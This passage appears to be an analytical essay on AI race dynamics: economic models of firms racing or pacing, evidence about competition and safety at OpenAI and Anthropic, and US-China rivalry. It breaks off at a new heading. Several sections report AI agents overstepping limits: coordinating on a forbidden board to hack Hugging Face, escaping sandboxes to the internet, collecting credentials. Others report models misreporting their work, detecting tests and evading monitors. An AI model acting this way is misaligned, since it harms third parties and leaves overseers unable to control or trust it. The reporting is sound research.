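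Racing and pacing can both be equilibria in the middle region because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both firms pace, they get lasting safety and higher expected profits than if they race. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader gets only a short safe period by holding back, and loses its lead. In one example, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader facing such a rival gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is under 2%, but it is enough to make the leader race. Two firms could therefore be stuck in a race even if both would prefer to pace, so we can't infer from their speed that they prefer racing.

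Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, so in the low-hazard region, a risk too small to slow the firms down may still be far too large for the public. Firms that also counted the harm to other people would race in fewer cases.

Faster progress on alignment makes pacing more likely, because a leader that rises with the threshold then gives up less growth. If g goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the two cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. This is an argument for public spending on alignment even if companies spend nothing more. But if the hazard rises linearly with distance above the threshold, racing is still an equilibrium in some cases, even with very fast safety progress. A leader already far above the threshold also keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

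Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm sees its rival's new models only when the rival deploys them, after a delay L. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. If the hazard never rises above the upper cut-off, pacing is an equilibrium in the middle region only if L is short enough.

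Firms that see less danger in racing need to find out much sooner when a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with their discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. (A racing firm adds one unit of capability per unit of time.) An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay. If the hazard is below the lower cut-off, no amount of openness produces lasting pacing, and if it is above the upper one, firms can pace despite any delay.

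### Why three labs take 18 months instead of 69

The models so far use abstract units, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures time in months. It examines a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab and maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

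Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Catastrophe becomes more likely as capability rises and less likely as safety knowledge grows. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, so an extra month of delay usually lowers the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period.

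The labs go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize instead of one in three. Second, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three, but the lab that speeds up counts only its own loss, a third of the total.

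A lab will accept a month of delay only if that cuts the total hazard by enough, and Gan calls the necessary cut a hurdle. Under the common rule, a month's delay costs the labs only 0.25%, because their payoffs arrive later. The contest adds a private cost of 2.5%, since a lab that delays alone is less likely to win the prize. Because each lab counts only a third of the hazard, its hurdle is three times the sum:

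3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

The table shows what happens when each force is present or absent. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's arrival formula to the research share in that row. The other results are Gan's own.

| Forces at work | Hurdle per month | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and unpriced risk | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
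| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Unpriced risk only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the gap the contest explains depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest from the full race lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap. If the labs already count the whole hazard, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters less when the gap is measured in months, where the contest accounts for about 37 of the 51 months if it is removed first and about 32 if it is removed second.

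The order matters because the forces multiply each other. Ignoring two-thirds of the hazard triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Some of the danger exists only when both forces are present, so no calculation can assign it to just one of them. Anyone who quotes the 91% should therefore say that the calculation took the contest first.

Gan's 18 months and 75% chance of catastrophe are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example, where both are judgements. Gan also assumes that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until they do. The safety share, the size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of compute (doubling every six months) are assumptions too. The 69 months is a result that depends on all of these inputs. Still, the calculation shows that if labs race this fast in such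 dangerous conditions, discounting and unpriced risk are too weak to explain it, so something like a prize must be motivating them.

If the chance of catastrophe in the race is lowered to 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when counted first and 20% when counted second, an average of 44%. Below about 12%, discounting and the risk labs ignore are enough on their own to push labs beyond the assumed research share. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium.

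A research share of 0.06% is nearly a halt, and the benchmark favours waiting because it leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what the labs earn by serving them. It also leaves out what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe, and counting those losses would favour even more caution. For anyone who doubts that an industry would wait nearly six years, a more useful comparison is a common rule that may add no more than 12 months. The best research share is then 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

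### Where the models agree and differ

In these models, developers take more risk when losing is worse for them. They take less risk when enmity is lower in the basic race, and when the contest is weaker in Gan's model. More competitors usually raise the risk too. In Gan's main case, two racing labs put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five labs put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. Gan also cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, who find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

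One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. A promise to go slowly therefore needs to bind the other labs too, and Gan doubts that the White House accord of September 2026 will slow the race, because it lets each lab set its own speed.

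The models disagree about whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer. This knowledge usually increases the danger in the basic race, but it helps firms to pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Teams in the basic race choose only once, so they can respond to news that a rival is close only by cutting safety. Firms that can keep responding can also use the information to detect cheating, which discourages it. Jensen and colleagues report a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which publishing capabilities reduces risk except in a very hostile race where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. Real developers adjust their plans constantly, so the case for openness seems stronger than the basic race's 2013 result suggests.

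A bigger disaster does not slow the race in every model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe that hurts everyone equally does not affect the decision to deploy first. In simplified form, suppose leading is worth F, following is worth S, and a disaster causes a loss of D with probability p whether the developer leads or follows. The developer then compares F − pD with S − pD. The pD terms cancel, so it may deploy even when it expects to lose overall. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as D grows.

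Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether slowing down reduces the risk. Tan assumes the rival is already racing, so a firm that waits faces the same danger and also loses the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too. Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they study the moment before a race starts. The size of the danger is therefore most likely to restrain leaders early, or when they have a clear lead and can see what their rivals are doing.

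Better safety research encourages pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's model, racing labs use part of the improvement to go faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. When safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. A company that doubles its alignment budget may therefore reduce the danger by less than expected, so its research speed is worth checking too.

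### Assumptions that reverse the result

A large enough lead removes the pressure to cut safety, as it does in the basic race model. If the labs in Gan's model learned nothing from safety research over time, going slowly would only keep them in danger for longer, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

The most important assumption is that safety costs performance. Suppose that in the basic race each unit of safety takes t units off a team's score instead of one. The leader can then afford safety of

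d ÷ (t × e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 when the safety tax t is 1, 0.5 when t is 0.4, and full safety when t is 0.2. Lowering the safety tax raises safety as much as lowering enmity by the same proportion. If safety makes the product better, t is negative, and every team chooses full safety however high the enmity. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable.

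Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the ability to check it will be scarce, so companies that can vouch for what their AI agents do will have an advantage. But they also expect companies to profit from deploying systems that nobody has checked, because the company keeps the gains while everyone shares the risk.

Both can happen at once, because customers pay for the kinds of safety they can see. Law could give companies a reason to provide the rest. But according to Bova and colleagues, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper on cooperation in responsible AI development identifies legal and economic incentives for AI companies to skimp on costly safety standards, compares them with those in other industries, and concludes that existing competition law probably won't solve the problem by itself.

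## Whether competition has cut safety work at AI companies

A company might skimp on safety to keep up with its rivals, as race models describe, but safety work can also slip for other reasons. A company may grow faster than it can hire safety researchers. It may find a precaution too expensive for what it achieves, or decide that a danger is smaller than it had thought. Safety work can also grow while its share of a company's resources falls. If a company's compute quadruples while safety's share falls from 10% to 6%, safety work gets 2.4 times as much compute as before.

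Competition is more likely to be the cause when a company loosens a safeguard soon after a rival's move or names its rivals as the reason. The case would be stronger if companies under heavy competitive pressure had cut more safety work than companies with a comfortable lead. A company that paid for a precaution while its rivals went without would be good evidence against this explanation.

No company has published its safety spending for long enough to show directly whether it has been cut. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute covers only one week. Most of the evidence is therefore about promises, tests and pauses, and it shows more about whether companies will slow down for safety than about how much alignment research they do.

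### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the update that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

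Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause. Its last two conditions are weaker than they sound. OpenAI could meet the condition on overall risk most easily after a rival had released a dangerous system, because a second one may then add little. The other condition requires only that OpenAI be more protective than the rival, however careless the rival is. If safeguards were scored out of 10 and the rival scored 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still comply. The least careful company able to build such a system would therefore set the minimum for every company with a similar clause.

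But the clause only permits OpenAI to make an adjustment. OpenAI promised to disclose any it made, and it doesn't appear to have announced one. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but it is weak evidence that the pressure has reduced any safeguard.

### Shorter tests

OpenAI released its new risk framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Competition would produce this result, because customers can go elsewhere during each extra week of testing before a launch.

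Automation could also explain a shorter testing schedule. Under the framework, OpenAI relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and a program may do in a day what used to take people weeks. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a review was. It would be more useful to know how many hours skilled testers had, what they tried, and whether they tested the version OpenAI released. But automated tests mostly look for dangers someone has already thought of. People need time to look for new ones, so a shorter schedule probably hurts that work most.

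CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors about the same problem: new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The immediate cause would be AI that speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still choose to wait before releasing a model, but competition makes waiting harder.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

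Anthropic dropped a firmer promise than any in OpenAI's framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company can't keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

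Anthropic openly named its rivals as the reason. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem: the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. This is the reasoning of Karnofsky's "competition" frame, and GovAI reports that Karnofsky led the policy's development.

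Anthropic's new policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A leader in the basic race model follows much the same rule, since it can take more precautions only when it is further ahead. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but the appendix remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

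Anthropic also raised $30 billion that month, and the policy took effect on the day that Hegseth met Amodei about the Pentagon's use of Claude. That meeting is unlikely to have prompted the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day, an author who takes "significant responsibility" for the decision says they had already been pushing for it.

Changed beliefs are a better alternative explanation. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because it might then have to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. A company could want to fix that even without competitors, though a pause would hurt it much less if nobody could overtake it.

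People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The post's author points out that earlier versions let Anthropic revise key commitments if "other AI developers aren't adhering to similar commitments", but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that going "from an unconditional to a conditional policy is of course massive". The commenter seems right about the text that most readers relied on, because allowing a company to abandon a commitment later is different from deciding in advance when it must.

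Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause training is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, but it isn't evidence that the company did less safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects in its new safety roadmap. A few months later it paused some of its training, although it had already dropped the pledge.

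### What Anthropic told investors

In October Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus states that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The prospectus is unusually direct about how these interests conflict.

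Anthropic told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't accept such limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue, which thezvi puts at $16.8 billion, so they earned at least $4.5 billion a month. Delaying a new model by a month would cost Anthropic less than that, because many customers would keep using the old one. But Yeni Şafak also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that free, downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a one-month delay could use up a quarter of that lead.

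In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company won't slow development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of building better AI. Anthropic had already told investors that safety research competes with model development for scarce compute.

Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they have a reason to include every possible problem. Anthropic's risks take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A warning that safety "could" slow the company down does not show that competition has already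 made it cut safety. The revenue figure is better evidence because it describes what has happened to the business and suggests how strongly customers reward speed.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

The events of July to October 2026 are the main evidence against the claim that competition has overridden safety. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

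OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any task that could run code or reach the internet, and let tasks resume one by one after checking them. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it tried smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the largest run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

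The changes caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and many tasks were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first, a small sign that it prioritized this work. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power used to run models wherever it applies. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't determine within another 30 minutes whether the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

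These costs may also help explain what happened before July. OpenAI could have paid for stronger isolation and closer monitoring earlier, and AI as Normal Technology argues that known methods would have prevented the break-in. Competition may explain why OpenAI hadn't paid for them, though it may also have underestimated what its agents could do. OpenAI's internal records might settle the question, but outsiders can't see how often someone proposed these measures and was overruled to meet a deadline.

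On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That leaves open whether an agent could do so with more effort.

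OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

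### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported was planned for October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a report that the model did not meet safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives OpenAI's milder explanation, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both accounts could be true, because misreporting its own work to users is a form of deception.

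OpenAI's second pause is the most persuasive case of a company choosing safety over competitive advantage, because of its timing. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and thezvi thought it was clearly the best model available. Despite the competitive pressure to respond quickly, OpenAI kept its training off for another nine days and withdrew its next model.

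The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. The new model was not clearly safer than the one OpenAI was already selling. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment in OpenAI's own tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The cited passage includes no comparison by OpenAI of 6.2 with 6.1, so 6.2 may still be a large improvement on the model it replaced.

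### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also had incidents. An outside company's test environment mistakenly gave Anthropic's models internet access, which the instructions prohibited. The Indian Express, citing the prospectus, reports that four models got into real systems without permission during exercises lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight.

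Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. The cybersecurity tests had resumed by 31 August. The company also delayed the first stage of training for an advanced new model by more than a month, its longest known delay, to protect its technology from theft. This kind of security counts as unclear under the sorting rule, and a company that cared only about winning might have accepted the same delay.

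### Why the companies stopped

A company might pause after an incident because it puts safety first, fears lawsuits or loses little by waiting. The details of its behaviour should differ depending on the reason.

A company that feared liability would first deal with whatever could harm outsiders. Much of what OpenAI did fits this. It cut its models off from the internet before it resumed training, and it has told more than 100 organisations, any of which could have a grievance, about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, and The Indian Express notes that such scrutiny could delay launches. But a company worried about safety would also start with containment, and fear of liability doesn't easily explain why OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest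 training run.

The pauses probably set the companies back less than it seems. OpenAI stopped training and some internal use, but customers could still use its existing models. Frontier developers are short of compute, so chips freed by a pause may be able to serve paying customers. The two leading companies also had their incidents within weeks of each other, and both held back some work in August, which limited how much ground either could lose to the other, though both could still lose ground to other companies. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

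OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public until 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* connects the decision to safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that the company wants to see how investors respond to Anthropic's offering first. The second reason alone would explain the delay, so it shouldn't count as a sacrifice for safety.

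All three motives probably played a part. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 is the hardest to explain without some real concern for safety, although a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product.

| Case and date | Trigger | Stated reason | Cost borne | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | None named | Rivals might release risky systems without safeguards | None | Weak evidence that competition cut safety, with no sign of use |
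| Shorter reviews at OpenAI, reported by April 2025 | Unknown | None known | None | Weak, because automation could explain it |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Rivals pressing ahead | Slowing alone would let less careful developers lead | Criticism | Strong for a weaker promise, weak for less research |
| OpenAI's first pause, August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Moderate evidence against |
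| Anthropic suspends tests and some training, summer 2026 | Its models entered real systems | Response to the incidents | Several weeks of limited work | Moderate to weak evidence against |
| Anthropic delays a new model, disclosed October 2026 | None named | Protection against theft | More than a month | Weak, because it also protects the business |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A model reached the internet | Stronger security | 11 days while a rival launched a model | Moderate evidence against |
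| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in its own tests | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | A release two and a half to seven weeks late | The best evidence against |

Almost all the counterexamples come from the months after a public embarrassment, and each known delay lasted weeks. They show that the leading companies will make modest sacrifices for safety despite competition once a danger is visible. None of them is yet known to have accepted a delay of half a year, or to have stopped before anything had gone wrong.

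Comparing companies doesn't separate the effect of competition from other causes either. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the leading companies have better safety grades than those trying to catch up, as one would expect if being ahead lets a company do more safety work. But the leaders' grades could be higher just because they have more money and because the founders of one of them, Anthropic, left OpenAI over worries about safety.

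### The "race to the top"

People more optimistic about competition think it can raise standards. Customers want models that follow instructions, so a company that makes its models more reliable should win business, and its rivals then have to copy it. Anthropic called this a "race to the top" and wanted its original scaling policy to start one.

Rivals copied some of Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI also has a framework that sets danger thresholds and requires safeguards once a model crosses them, and in 2025 it promised to publish reports on how well those safeguards work. But *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that competitors never made similar commitments to pause, which left Anthropic's pledge as a "unilateral handicap". Companies may also copy each other's exceptions. Ten months after OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to a careless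 rival, Anthropic made its own pledge depend on what competitors do. These changes made the two policies less strict and more alike, but there is no evidence that the first caused the second, and Anthropic's earlier policies already allowed revisions of this kind.

Some good practice now spreads through law rather than competition. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to show how it meets requirements in California and the European Union, though it says some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. When two companies publish similar safety documents, competition isn't always the reason.

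The argument about customers has better support. An investment analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times said the immediate question about "model misbehavior" was how it would affect AI companies' ability to grow. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra partly on how closely its documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions. Making a model follow directions is alignment work, and it seems to have helped sell this model.

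Yet the same model got worse in ways that a customer would rarely notice. According to the test results that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. An office worker can't tell whether the model would behave differently if it detected no monitoring, so competition for customers encourages only part of the work that alignment requires.

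A company can also earn more by being less careful. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7–2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Some of these customers may have broken terms unrelated to safety. Anthropic keeps earning money from them while it investigates, and it expects their share of revenue to fall as it enforces its rules more strictly. If its rivals don't also become stricter, they will get some of that money.

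## Whether rivalry between the United States and China crowds out alignment

American AI companies compete mainly with one another, but politicians in Washington talk about China as the rival. People who want more alignment work disagree about what the rivalry with China means for it. Some think it takes time, money and political support away from alignment. Others think the United States can take the time to be careful only if it is well ahead, so limits on chip exports and faster building at home would themselves be safety measures.

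Advocates of staying ahead and opponents of racing both believe that a close race is dangerous. In *2028*, a policy paper of 14 May 2026 that argues for staying ahead, Anthropic warns that neck-and-neck competition could push developers in both countries to release models too quickly, and could make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Opponents of racing say much the same. The two camps disagree about whether trying to pull ahead ends the close race or makes it fiercer.

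### What has to be true

Rivalry crowds out alignment only if alignment would otherwise have received some of the resources spent on the rivalry. The Pentagon, for example, would probably have spent much of its drone money on other weapons. Crowding out also requires that leaders are responding to China, rather than to profits or a general dislike of regulation, which would lead to many of the same choices. Finally, it requires that alignment is of little use for winning, because a government that expected unreliable AI to lose wars would spend more on alignment as the rivalry grew.

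A lead over China improves safety only if three conditions hold. Export controls and faster building must produce the lead. The leader must then slow down at the right moment and use the time for alignment. China must also not cancel the benefit by speeding up in response or refusing to cooperate on safety.

If the United States were 12 months of progress ahead of China and paused AI development, China would need 12 months to catch up at the pace the Americans had kept. If a chip shortage held China to half that pace, it would need 24 months. Export controls could therefore make a lead last longer as well as create one. A pause would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new American models to copy.

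### The race argument in lobbying

In an April 2026 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote policies it wanted. One of the four, a journalist, presents much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The account begins in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, in a sponsored magazine article, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

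| Date | Who used the argument | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over users' data | Room to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment |
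| 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in an essay | An alliance of countries that grows quickly and denies rivals key chips |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in an essay | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in a full-page newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan to win the "AI War" |

Some of these people stood to gain. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir, which also urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the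 industry, calls the arms-race idea "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

These examples are good evidence that the race argument has been useful to the companies that make it, but weaker evidence that lobbying changed what officials did, because China had announced its ambitions and the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The examples also don't show that alignment lost funding. The federal government had no sizeable alignment budget in 2017, so at most the race kept one from growing.

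There is a stronger case that rivalry reduces the political room for alignment. Companies and investors have repeatedly used China as an argument against safety rules, from Zuckerberg's testimony to an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, invoking China should also help people win support for alignment.

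People worried about catastrophic risks from AI also helped to shape US policy on the race with China. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. The controls count as strategic control, but some of their designers probably saw them as safety measures from the start.

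### "Better dead than Red"

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe three dangers for a country that races to build AI far more capable than people: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. They argue that racing leaves less time for alignment, diverts researchers and money from it, encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research with China harder. Their arguments are about incentives, and they don't measure how much safety work has been lost.

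Their nuclear comparison comes from a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. The three men fear that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind seemed intolerable. Schmidt and Wang, who also appear in the table above, urge America to compete even though they fear where the competition leads.

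Officials wouldn't need to be fanatics to take such a gamble. Suppose an official gives a safe American victory a value of 1, a safe Chinese victory 0.8 and a catastrophe 0. If racing guarantees victory and holding back guarantees a safe defeat, racing is worth 1 − p, where p is the risk of catastrophe, so the official will race at any risk below 20%. If racing gives only an even chance of winning, it is worth 0.9 × (1 − p), and the limit falls to about 11%. But if the official believes China will run the same risk whatever America does, the risk no longer affects the choice, as in Tan's model, and racing looks better at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

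Officials' beliefs about China therefore matter as much as their dislike of it. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to be first to superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could push it into one. Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. Both could be right, since a country can want the best AI industry without gambling on superintelligence. Xi Jinping's speeches fit that description fairly well, since they call for winning superiority in AI and keeping it under human control.

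The comparison has limits. No American official is on record as accepting a double-digit risk of losing control, and many probably think the risk is tiny and so would not see racing as a gamble. Nuclear deterrence also depended on each side fearing the other's response, while a misaligned system could do harm that neither government chose.

The Cold War also offers a more hopeful precedent. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share alignment research for the same reason, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. But some alignment methods make an AI system more useful to its owner, whereas permissive action links add little to a weapon's power. Washington would probably hesitate to give Beijing a method that made Chinese military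 AI follow orders better.

### The case for a lead

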